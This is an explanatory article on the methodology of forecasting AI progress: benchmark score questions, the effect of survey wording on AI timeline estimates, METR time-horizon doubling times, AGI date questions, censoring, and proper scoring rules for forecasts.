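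Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, the level at which Murphy and colleagues call the benchmark saturated. Saturation makes a question harder to resolve, because testers have little reason to keep running a benchmark that models have nearly solved. Under LEAP's rules, if nobody reports a score in the year before a resolution date, the Forecasting Research Institute decides the answer with at least three outside experts. If Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, changes the original problems, the institute will pay for a test on the April 2025 version.

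LEAP's fourth survey, in late 2025, asked about the hard problems in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the best model solved 53% of the medium-difficulty problems but none of the hard ones. The experts' median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, already matching the forecast for 2030.

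The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader's comment under the institute's post points out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The median of 14% corresponds to about two. When the survey went out, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Anyone who looked at that combined total had reason to expect 20% fairly soon.

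A benchmark with 15 problems has only 16 possible scores, so a smooth curve is a poor fit because it gives probability to impossible scores such as 14%. Metaculus has a discrete version of the numeric format for these cases. Forecasters give a probability to each possible value, and the log score uses that probability instead of a density.

Questions about the *highest* score also have a natural lower end at the current record. LiveCodeBench Pro changes its problems over time, and later models may do worse on a new set, but the institute says that the question will resolve at 33% or higher because that record already stands. A writer could close the lower end at the record so that the range leaves out scores that can no longer happen. This is safe only if everyone agrees on the record. OpenAI's own test of o3 on FrontierMath gave about 25%, but Epoch AI's best result for the same model was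 18.7%, which a lower end closed at 25% would have excluded.

### Why percentages compress near 100%

On September 1, 2026, the top seven models on LiveCodeBench, which is older and easier than the Pro version, scored between 88.2% and 90.5%, according to Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard* (2026). Although the gap is only 2.3 points, the best model made about a fifth fewer mistakes than the seventh, failing on 9.5% of the problems rather than 11.8%.

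The effect gets stronger closer to the top. Odds in the table are the share of problems solved divided by the share failed.

| Score | Error rate | Odds of solving a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1 to 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 999 to 1 |

Raising a benchmark score from 50% to 90% cuts errors to a fifth and takes up 40 points of the axis, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% cuts them to a tenth but takes up less than one point. On a Metaculus range from 0 to 100, each of the 200 cells is half a point wide. A model that fails once in 250 attempts therefore falls in the same cell as one that fails once in 10,000, so a forecaster can't distinguish them, even though that may be the only difference that matters to someone deciding whether to let an AI system work unsupervised.

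If the current score is already high, the question should ask for the error rate on a logarithmic axis. If the score could plausibly end up near either 0% or 100%, an axis spaced by the logarithm of the odds is better, because it stretches both ends equally. Forecasters can still enter percentages while the organiser changes the spacing of the axis. If all the plausible answers lie between about 20% and 80%, the question can keep an ordinary percentage axis, because the spacing hardly differs in that range.

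Using odds also changes which forecasts look worst. The other four benchmarks in the AI Digest survey covered coding (SWE-bench Verified), security competitions (Cybench), everyday computer use (OSWorld) and mathematics. The forecasts and outcomes come from Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Miss in points | Miss as a ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 1.7 |
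| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 20.0 | 2.8 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 1.03 |

The SWE-bench miss is little more than half the OSWorld miss in points but about the same size in odds, because the SWE-bench forecast was closer to the top of the scale, where each point changes the odds more.

Error rates also have a weakness, because benchmarks contain mistakes. Epoch AI cites analyses suggesting that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, and found that all the models it had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of them. The median forecast of 88% was above that practical ceiling. A question about whether the error rate will fall from 6% to 3% would mostly measure how models cope with flawed problems.

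A perfect score is also hard to handle, because an error rate of zero has no logarithm and the odds become infinite. A common fix is to add half a problem to both the solved and failed counts. A perfect result on a 15-problem test then gives odds of 31 to 1, which is about as high as 15 problems can support.

### The MATH forecasts of 2021

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind entered probability distributions and competed for $5,000 per question. One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model scored 6.9% at the time. The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%. The actual result was 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*), far out in the upper tail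 of their combined distribution.

The forecasters had expected AI to pass 50% on MATH only in 2025, and even that had surprised Steinhardt, who thought it too optimistic. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, predicting 57.1% when the result was about 68%. Their miss on MATH looked worse because researchers published the 50.3% result on the day the question resolved.

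Hypermind's answer format was partly responsible for the thin tails, because the interface limited how large a standard deviation forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, had written in notes on the MMLU forecast, "Why is the max SD so low???" In a comment on Steinhardt's post, Lifland gave a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside the 90% interval, instead of outside it, without the limit.

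For MATH, Lifland hadn't reached the maximum standard deviation but would have put more weight on high scores if the interface had let forecasters combine several curves. Metaculus lets them combine up to five curves, each with its own weight.

An invented forecast shows why one curve is not enough here. Suppose a forecaster expects a score of about 12.7% but wants to leave a 2.5% chance of a breakthrough above 50%. A single bell curve would need a standard deviation of about 19 points, which puts 38% of its probability below 6.9%, a score that models had already reached, and 25% below zero. A sensible forecaster would therefore narrow the curve and lose the upper tail. With two curves, the forecaster can put 90% of the weight on a narrow one around 12% and 10% on a wide one centred on 40%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. This also gives a 2.5% chance of a score above 50%, with almost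 no probability below the existing record. On a Metaculus question with a range from 0 to 100, the two-curve forecast would have had a baseline score of about −76 when the result was 50.3%. The narrow curve alone would have scored −230, the worst possible.

A better interface would not have fixed the forecast, though. Lifland thought it 90% likely that 50.3% would still have been above the 95% quantile if the forecasters could have drawn any distribution. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a MATH forecast for 2026, made with a tool that allowed any distribution. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was already at about the 75% quantile of that forecast for 2026. Most of the error therefore came from mistaken beliefs about progress, and the format made the forecasters look somewhat more confident than they were.

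The following year's results support the same conclusion. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several groups' forecasts of the best MATH score in June 2023, which was 69.6%. Metaculus's forecast and Steinhardt's own both comfortably covered the MATH and MMLU results. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again missed MMLU by a wide margin. One participant recalled the cap on widths and suspected that seeing the current scores in the interface had also led uninformed forecasters to predict lower scores.

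But forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament didn't give wide tails either, even though there was no such cap and they were asked directly for a 95% quantile. In the first stage, in mid-2022, the superforecasters' 95% quantile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, which models passed a year early.

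## Equivalent questions that got different answers: AI milestones and task lengths

Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest predicted how high a benchmark score would be on a set date. They could instead have predicted when the score would reach a set level. A forecaster would base both predictions on the same beliefs, so they should be consistent. In surveys of AI researchers, however, answers to such pairs of questions often conflict, even when the questions are logically equivalent.

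The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the October 2023 survey, which was answered by 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. The survey's main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

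### A probability for each year, or a year for each probability

The organisers randomly gave half the respondents dates and asked for probabilities (the fixed-year wording), and gave the other half probabilities and asked for dates (the fixed-probability wording). *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answers for high-level machine intelligence.

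| Wording | Question | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-year | How likely is it within 10, 20 and 40 years? | 10%, 30%, 50% |
| Fixed-probability | In how many years will the chance reach 10%, 50% and 90%? | 5, 20, 50 years |

Both rows give points on a cumulative distribution, and the fixed-probability answers are its quantiles. If wording had no effect, the two rows would lie on roughly the same curve. Instead, the typical respondent put a 10% chance at 10 years and a 50% chance at 40 years under one wording, but at 5 and 20 years under the other.

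When Grace and colleagues combined each group's answers, the forecast reached a 50% chance after 34 years with the fixed-year wording and after 17 years with the fixed-probability wording. Respondents were randomly assigned to a wording, so the two groups should have held similar opinions, and the wording almost certainly caused the difference.

The gap also appears for the automation of retail sales jobs. The median fixed-year respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043, but Adamczewski found that about 85% of the fixed-probability group expected a 50% chance by that year or earlier.

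Equivalent questions have still received different answers despite careful drafting. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), the organisers asked test respondents to explain aloud how they understood each question. They also kept the wording consistent for each person to avoid confusion.

An earlier version of the 2023 paper by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describes how some respondents were still confused. Some wrote a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years. Another 196 gave lower probabilities for later dates, although the chance that a milestone has been reached can't fall over time. Seven of those also gave sets of answers that added up to 100%, perhaps because they thought they were dividing 100% among three periods, as in a multiple-choice question.

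### Four surveys and a headline

AI Impacts publishes one combined date for each milestone, weighting the two wordings equally. The table's second milestone, "full automation of labor", is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The figures come from the 2024 version of the paper.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
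| High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labor, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2047 headline is 24 years after the survey. The fixed-probability wording alone would have given 2040 (17 years), and the fixed-year wording alone would have given 2057 (34 years). The 17-year difference between the wordings is larger than the 13-year drop in the headline between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

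The drop still reflects a change of opinion, because AI Impacts used both wordings in both years. Even the fixed-year group's estimate of 34 years in 2023 was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022. Wording therefore distorts a single survey's dates more than it distorts comparisons between surveys that use the same mix of wordings.

Comparisons with other surveys are riskier. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 with a fixed-probability question. Part of any difference between their dates and AI Impacts' combined ones will come from the wording. In 2019, a separate team, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, contacted the 2016 respondents again, along with new ones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports their result, an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, under a slightly different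 definition. They could match only 49 people individually across the two surveys, too few to say much about how opinions had changed.

AI Impacts most recently surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. Respondents to the 2023 survey had said 27 years, or 2050. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, though with more human direction than the 2023 question allowed.

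### From three answers to a curve

Three points don't show what a respondent thinks about any other year. They also can't be averaged across the two wordings, because one group gave probabilities and the other gave years. Grace and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves.

They used the gamma distribution, which covers only positive waiting times. Its density at a wait of t years is proportional to

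t^(k − 1) × e^(−t / θ)

The number k sets the shape, and θ stretches the curve along the time axis. For each respondent, a computer searches for the k and θ that minimise

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the respondent's probabilities, t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the matching years, and F is the curve's cumulative distribution.

Suppose one respondent gave the median fixed-probability answers of 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years fits well, giving probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates. The same curve also shows what that person should have answered under the other wording:

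| Years from the survey | This respondent's curve | Median fixed-year answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 81% | 50% |

Many real respondents' answers fit less neatly, since a curve with two parameters can match any two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases the fitted curve matches two answers and misses the third by a wide margin. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

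The ignored answer is always the one at 10% or 90%, never the one at 50%, and the formula explains why. A curve that has already climbed to 100% at the respondent's 90% point loses only 0.1² = 0.01 there, however absurd its odds. A curve that is equally far off at the 50% point can lose 0.5² = 0.25. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead, which for each answer is

−[p ln F(t) + (1 − p) ln(1 − F(t))]

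As with the log score, the penalty for unwarranted certainty has no limit.

The last step combines everyone's curves in a linear pool, and the headline date is when the pooled curve reaches 50%. As a rough check, the mean fixed-year answers were 34.7% at 20 years and 54.6% at 40, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% at about 35 years. The fitted curves gave 34 years, so the fitting contributed little to the gap.

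### Why nobody averages the years

Averaging the fixed-probability group's years directly can be misleading because some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. If one answer in a hundred is "never", the mean is at least a million years. For a 90% chance of full automation of labor, the median answer was 100 years and the mean was about a million.

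Ordinary long waits cause a milder version of the same problem. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a survey in which people guessed the year that other members of the public would give for a milestone in AI subjective experience. The median guess was 2050 and the mean was 2118.

Averaging probabilities avoids this, because a person who says "never" contributes 0% at every date and can't lower the average further. The result hardly depends on whether the organisers enter "never" as 100 million years or another very large number.

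### What the reanalysis changed

Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis with different choices at each step. Replacing the squared error with the log loss barely changed the combined curve. Replacing the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three answers also barely changed it, even though some individual gamma fits had been terrible. Most fits were acceptable, and averaging largely removed the effect of the bad ones.

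The method of combining people's forecasts mattered much more. Adamczewski preferred the median of the curves to the mean, and pooled the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight. The table shows when each version reaches each of three probabilities.

| Analysis | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
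| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The last row changes several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the median. But Adamczewski also compared the mean and the median with everything else held constant. For every milestone examined, the median curve starts lower and finishes higher than the mean curve, so it rises over a shorter period.

The year 2843 shows why the mean and median give different dates. By 2100, respondents' probabilities for full automation of labor form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The mean can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of the curves stay near zero, so it remains below 80% for centuries. The median passes 80% as soon as slightly more than half the respondents do. This hides the doubters, who dominate the mean's late dates, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

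Two questions about nearly the same event cause an even larger gap than the choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents in 2023 put the even chance for occupations 69 years later than the one for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but suggest several possible causes:

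- Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Respondents to the occupation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have made the obstacles more vivid.
- Some may have pictured physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines instead of when the machines would be feasible.

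Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at seven articles that cited the survey and gave the figure for tasks, occupations or both. Six gave only the figure for tasks, and the seventh gave both.

### Which wording is more accurate?

The cause of the gap between fixed years and fixed probabilities is also unknown. The fixed-probability wording may contribute by implying that the milestone will eventually become 90% likely. A sceptic can easily enter 0% for a given year, but has to write "never" in a box meant for a number to express the same view. But this would mainly affect sceptics, and typical answers differ too.

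People may also prefer small round numbers in whatever unit the question uses. A small percentage implies a late arrival and a small number of years implies an early one, so this preference would shift the two groups' answers in opposite directions. That would fit the medians of 10% and 30% in one group and 5 and 20 years in the other, but it is only a conjecture.

Adamczewski questions whether researchers have a settled distribution in mind at all, since their answers depend so much on wording. They may make one up on the spot, in which case "undefined or unstable" may describe expert opinion better than either 17 or 34 years.

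Nobody has shown which wording is more accurate. The milestones reached so far can't settle it alone, because they arrived early and so favor whichever wording gives earlier dates. A fair test has to include the milestones that haven't arrived. The 2023 survey covered 39 specific tasks, so one could wait until 2033, count how many of them AI can do, and compare that number with the one implied by each group's probabilities. Until then, giving both wordings equal weight is a compromise made without knowing how accurate either is.

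### How high by 2026, or when will it reach eight hours?

LEAP's eighth survey has another pair of linked questions, this time answered by the same panel. They concern METR's "time horizon", which measures the difficulty of the software tasks an AI model can complete. METR first times human experts on more than a hundred tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a task takes a human, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 80% time horizon is the human completion time at which that predicted chance is 80%. The model itself usually takes much less time.

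Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would achieve by the end of 2026, and the year a model would first reach 8 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year a model reaches 8 hours |
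|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The first is a numeric question and the second is a date question, but a record links them because it can only rise. Write R(t) for the record at date t and T(x) for the date on which the record first reaches x hours. If the record stands at 8 hours or more at the end of 2026, it must have reached 8 hours by then. If it reached 8 hours by then, it can't have dropped back. The two statements describe the same event, so

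P(R(t) ≥ x) = P(T(x) ≤ t)

Todd, a member of the panel, forecast about 6 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of roughly 5 to 9. The probability Todd placed above 8 hours is also Todd's probability that the 8-hour date falls in 2026 or earlier. If Todd's answer to the date question implied a different probability, one of the two answers would not match Todd's beliefs.

The link doesn't hold for quantities that can fall. A company's annualized revenue might pass $30 billion in October but end the year at $28 billion. A date question about reaching $30 billion would then resolve as October. METR's record could also fall if METR revised its old measurements, as it did in March 2026 after finding a calculation error. Question writers can prevent disputes by stating which version of the figures counts.

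### The doubling time behind the answers

The equation also holds for medians. A forecaster whose median for the end of 2026 is 3.4 hours thinks there is an even chance that the record will reach 3.4 hours by then. A median date of 2030 for 8 hours means an even chance that the record will reach 8 hours by 2030. Both answers are therefore points on the curve of the forecaster's median record at each date.

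Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes

log₂(8 / 3.4) = 1.23 doublings

The middle of 2030 is 3.5 years after the end of 2026, which gives one doubling every 3.5 / 1.23 = 2.8 years. The doubling time is 2.4 years if "2030" means the start of the year and 3.2 years if it means the end.

The same calculation works for the months before the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours on April 20.

| Group | Implied doubling time to the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
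|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7 months | 2.8 years |
| Superforecasters | 7 months | 1.3 years |
| Public | 8 months | 7.4 years |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR reports very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons. The experts' answer for 2026 therefore matches the long-run trend almost exactly, but their answer for 8 hours implies that growth will then slow to about a fifth of that rate. If the seven-month trend continued from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, the record would reach 8 hours in September 2027.

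More recent growth makes the contrast larger. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR updated its tasks in January 2026, estimates that task lengths are now growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. The post also predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. But even a return to the old rate would mean doubling every seven months, rather than every 34.

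On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which raised the record 80% horizon to 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already 1.05 doublings above the starting record, while the experts expected 1.18 by the end of December. If the record doubles every seven months from there, it will reach 8 hours in February 2027. Todd judged in October that 6 hours by the end of the year still seemed on track.

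METR's list had no newer measurement on September 2, 2026, although companies had released several models since May. The reason may have more to do with METR's tests than with the models. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its updated suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A forecaster who expected METR to run out of hard tasks could reasonably give a late date for 8 hours without expecting AI progress to slow down. The same delay would lower the answer to a numeric question about a later year, so the date and numeric answers would still be consistent.

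### Whose doubling time is it?

The experts' 2.8 years may not be any expert's belief. As with the Millennium Prize deadlines, the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other. Here are three invented experts, with each date taken as the middle of the year:

| Expert | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year for 8 hours | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 hours | 2028 | 0.9 years |
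| B | 3.4 hours | 2035 | 6.9 years |
| C | 5 hours | 2030 | 5.2 years |
| Median of each column | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 5.2 years |

The medians of the two forecasts are 3.4 hours and 2030, the same as in the survey, and together they imply a doubling time of 2.8 years. None of the three experts expects a doubling time close to that, and the median of their own doubling times is 5.2 years. With other invented experts, the median could just as easily be shorter than 2.8 years. An organiser who has the individual answers should therefore calculate each person's doubling time before taking the median.

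Even a single forecaster's two medians can mislead. Suppose someone gives a 45% chance that the fast trend will continue and the record will reach 8 hours during 2027. This forecaster has little idea what will happen if the trend breaks, so they spread the other 55% evenly over 2028 to 2050. The cumulative probability passes 50% early in 2030, so their median is 2030, although 2027 is by far the most likely year. If their median for the end of 2026 is 3.4 hours, they appear to predict a doubling time of about two and a half years. But they think the trend will either continue or break, and don't particularly expect steady growth at that slower rate. The 25% quantile of their date forecast, which falls in 2027, would reveal this.

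## A date that may never come: when will artificial general intelligence arrive?

Few forecasters doubt that some model will eventually reach METR's eight-hour mark. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work people can do, is harder to ask about with a date question, because a forecaster can reasonably believe that it will never arrive. Metaculus lets forecasters express that belief at the far end of a range of dates, while LEAP asks about it separately.

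### One distribution or two questions

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) asks for a single distribution over dates. To count as general AI, one software system must meet four conditions, including reliably passing a two-hour test in which human judges try to tell it from a person.

In February 2025, the Metaculus question's range ran to December 2199. The combined forecast had a median of April 4, 2030, with 1.7% of the probability beyond the range. That 1.7% covers arrival in 2200, arrival in 3000 and no arrival at all. Metaculus has since shortened the range to end in 2080, so forecasters with the same beliefs would now put more probability beyond it.

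In October 2026, Metaculus listed a median forecast of November 2030 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, with lower and upper quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036. By early December, it listed a median of April 15, 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters.

LEAP's eighth survey, in spring 2026, split the question in two. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panel will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

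The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement by then, the experts' quartiles were 2039, 2050 and 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

LEAP's split lets sceptics answer naturally. Someone who thinks AGI is 30% likely this century can enter 30% and then say when it would come if it does. But the second answer describes a future they don't expect and may not have thought about much.

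### Why the median is 2057 and not 2050

To get the overall probability of AGI by a given year, multiply LEAP's two answers:

P(by year t) = P(before 2100) × P(by year t, if before 2100)

| Year | Probability by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall probability by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the year when the last column reaches 50%. In that year, the conditional probability is 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%, halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation therefore gives an overall median of about 2057.

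This gap widens as the forecaster becomes more doubtful. With the same conditional quartiles, a forecaster who gave a 95% chance of AGI before 2100 would have an overall median of about 2052, while one who gave 67% would have a median of 2065. If the forecaster gave less than 50%, the overall median would be after 2099 or wouldn't exist.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains the condition alongside the results, but the heading above them omits it and refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050." Anyone who reads only the heading will conclude that the experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050, when their answers imply about 40%.

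Dropping the condition also distorts comparisons with Metaculus, whose median already allows for the possibility that AGI never comes. The reported medians, 2030 for Metaculus and 2050 for LEAP, are 20 years apart, but the gap is about 27 years when both allow for that possibility. Most of that gap must come from other differences. Metaculus and LEAP define AGI differently and ask different people, and LEAP's date is the year in which most of a panel agrees that AGI has arrived, which could be well after it first exists.

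### Multiplying medians from different people

The 40% and the 2057 are approximations, because the two medians may come from different experts, as they may in the METR questions. Three invented experts show how far off the multiplication can be:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| B | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |
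| Median of each column | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Expert C thinks today's methods will either succeed soon or not at all. The product of the first two medians is 40%, but the median of the experts' overall probabilities is 27%. As with doubling times, the organiser should combine each person's two answers before taking the median.

The error isn't always this large. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) published eight members' individual probabilities of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The median for 2100 was 80%. Dividing each member's probability for 2050 by their probability for 2100 gives their probability that AGI arrives by 2050 if it arrives by 2100, and the median of these was also 80%. Multiplying the two medians gives 64%, close to the members' actual median of 65% for 2050. The error may be just as small for LEAP's experts, but we can't tell from their published medians.

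### Censoring

If the event hasn't happened by the last date a question covers, we know only that it will happen later or never. Statisticians call this right-censoring. A typical case is a medical trial that ends while some patients are still alive. The researchers know that those patients survived to the end of the trial, but not how long they will live.

Metaculus gives the example of a question on when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would first fly. It resolved as "> March 29, 2022", meaning after the last date in its range. The booster flew in April 2023, but the question would have resolved the same way if SpaceX had scrapped it. A forecast that puts 20% beyond the last date also doesn't distinguish between late and never. LEAP's remaining 20% includes people who expect AGI in 2105 and people who think it's impossible.

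Censoring makes the mean date useless. If a forecaster gives any probability to "never", the mean is infinite. If the organiser instead counts "never" and every date beyond the range as the last date in the range, the mean depends on where the range ends. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI never comes, and the mean date for the other 90% is 2033. The overall mean is about 2040 if the range ends in 2100, 2050 if it ends in 2200 and 2130 if it ends in 3000.

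Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a prediction-market copy of the Metaculus question. It displays an expected value of 2036.38 on a range that ends in 2100. That figure isn't comparable with Metaculus's median, and a longer range could raise it even if no trader changed their forecast.

Medians and other quantiles work better, if the organiser counts the people who answer "never". Samotsvety also asked its members for the year by which AGI would be 90% likely. Six gave years from 2075 to 2250, and two had "N/A". One of those two gave a 75% chance by 2050 and only 78% by 2100, so their probability may never reach 90%. The median year is 2160 without those two members and 2225 if they count as later than any date.

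A date question may also lead people to neglect the possibility that the event never happens. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, with a 95% quantile of 2120, according to Hadshar. That leaves at most 5% for never. Yet the same group gave only a 74.8% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, which leaves about 25% for later or never. The experts' answers were similar, with a 95% quantile of 2097 on the date question and an 85% chance of Bostrom's agreement by 2100. The two questions describe different events, so the format is only one possible explanation. A simple precaution is to mention the possibility of "never" in the title, as Metaculus does in "When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?"

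### Scoring an event that hasn't happened

The log score extends easily to censored outcomes. Write f(t) for the forecaster's density at date t, F(t) for the cumulative distribution, and c for the last date:

- If the event happens at date t, on or before c: score = ln f(t)
- If it hasn't happened by c: score = ln(1 − F(c))

The second line is the log of the probability placed after the last date. Metaculus uses the same rule for numbers beyond an open end. A forecaster who put 20% after that date would score ln(0.20) = −1.61, and one who put 1.7% would score −4.07.

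Under this rule, LEAP's two-part design and Metaculus's single distribution are equivalent. Let q be the probability that the event happens by the last date, and g(t) the density over dates if it does. The overall density is then q × g(t), so

ln f(t) = ln q + ln g(t)

The first term is the log score for the yes-or-no part and the second is the log score for the date. If the event doesn't happen, there is no date to score and the forecaster gets ln(1 − q). LEAP's usual rules are harder to combine, because the Brier score for the probability has no unit and the quantile penalties for the date are in years.

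Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that the censored log score is proper if when observation stops is independent of when the event happens, given what the forecaster knows. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) also assumes independence. A last date that the organiser fixes in advance satisfies this condition.

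The condition fails if the organiser stops because of how things are going. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, a 30% chance of arriving between 2036 and 2060, and a 30% chance of coming later or never. The organiser plans to run the question until 2060 but will stop in 2035 if progress has stalled, which happens in exactly the futures where AGI doesn't arrive by 2060. In those futures the score depends only on the total probability after 2035, so the forecaster never gains by putting probability on "later or never". Their best answer is to move that whole 30% into the 2036 to 2060 period, which leaves a forecast of 60% for that period and no chance that AGI comes later or never.

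LEAP could have this problem because its question depends on the panel still existing. If the panel closes in 2040 for reasons unrelated to AI, an organiser can score the answers as censored in that year, but the same score would be biased if the panel closed because AGI had stopped looking likely.

CRPS needs more care, because one published extension, survival-CRPS, can reward false forecasts. It adds up F(t)² over the time before the event. If the event happens, it also adds up (1 − F(t))² over all the time after it, including the time after the last date. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave 20% to "never" therefore loses 0.04 for every year after the last date, without limit. If the event doesn't happen, the score stops at the last date, so the forecaster gains nothing to offset that risk. Rindt and colleagues point out that, with a fixed last date, forecasters would do best by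 claiming that the event is certain to happen by then. In one of their simulations, the true distribution scored 3.9 and a false one scored 1.6, where lower is better.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, repair the score by ending both sums at the last date. Each remaining term is then the Brier score for the question "will it have happened by date t?", which has a known answer, and the total is proper. But no repair can recover information from after the last date. Jonkers and colleagues show that with a fixed cutoff, two forecasts that agree up to the cutoff get the same score, whatever they imply about later dates.

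### Early arrivals get scored first

Most date questions about AI are still open, and the ones that have resolved are those where the event came early. A track record based only on resolved questions is therefore misleading, even when the forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

Suppose an organiser opened 100 date questions at the start of 2021, each about an event that was equally likely to happen at any time in the next 20 years. The forecasters knew this, so every forecast had a median at the end of 2030. By the end of 2026, about 30 of the events would have happened, on average seven years before the median. Anyone who looked only at those 30 would conclude that the forecasters had expected events much too late. The average CRPS on those 30 questions would be 4.3 years, compared with 3.3 years once all 100 had resolved.

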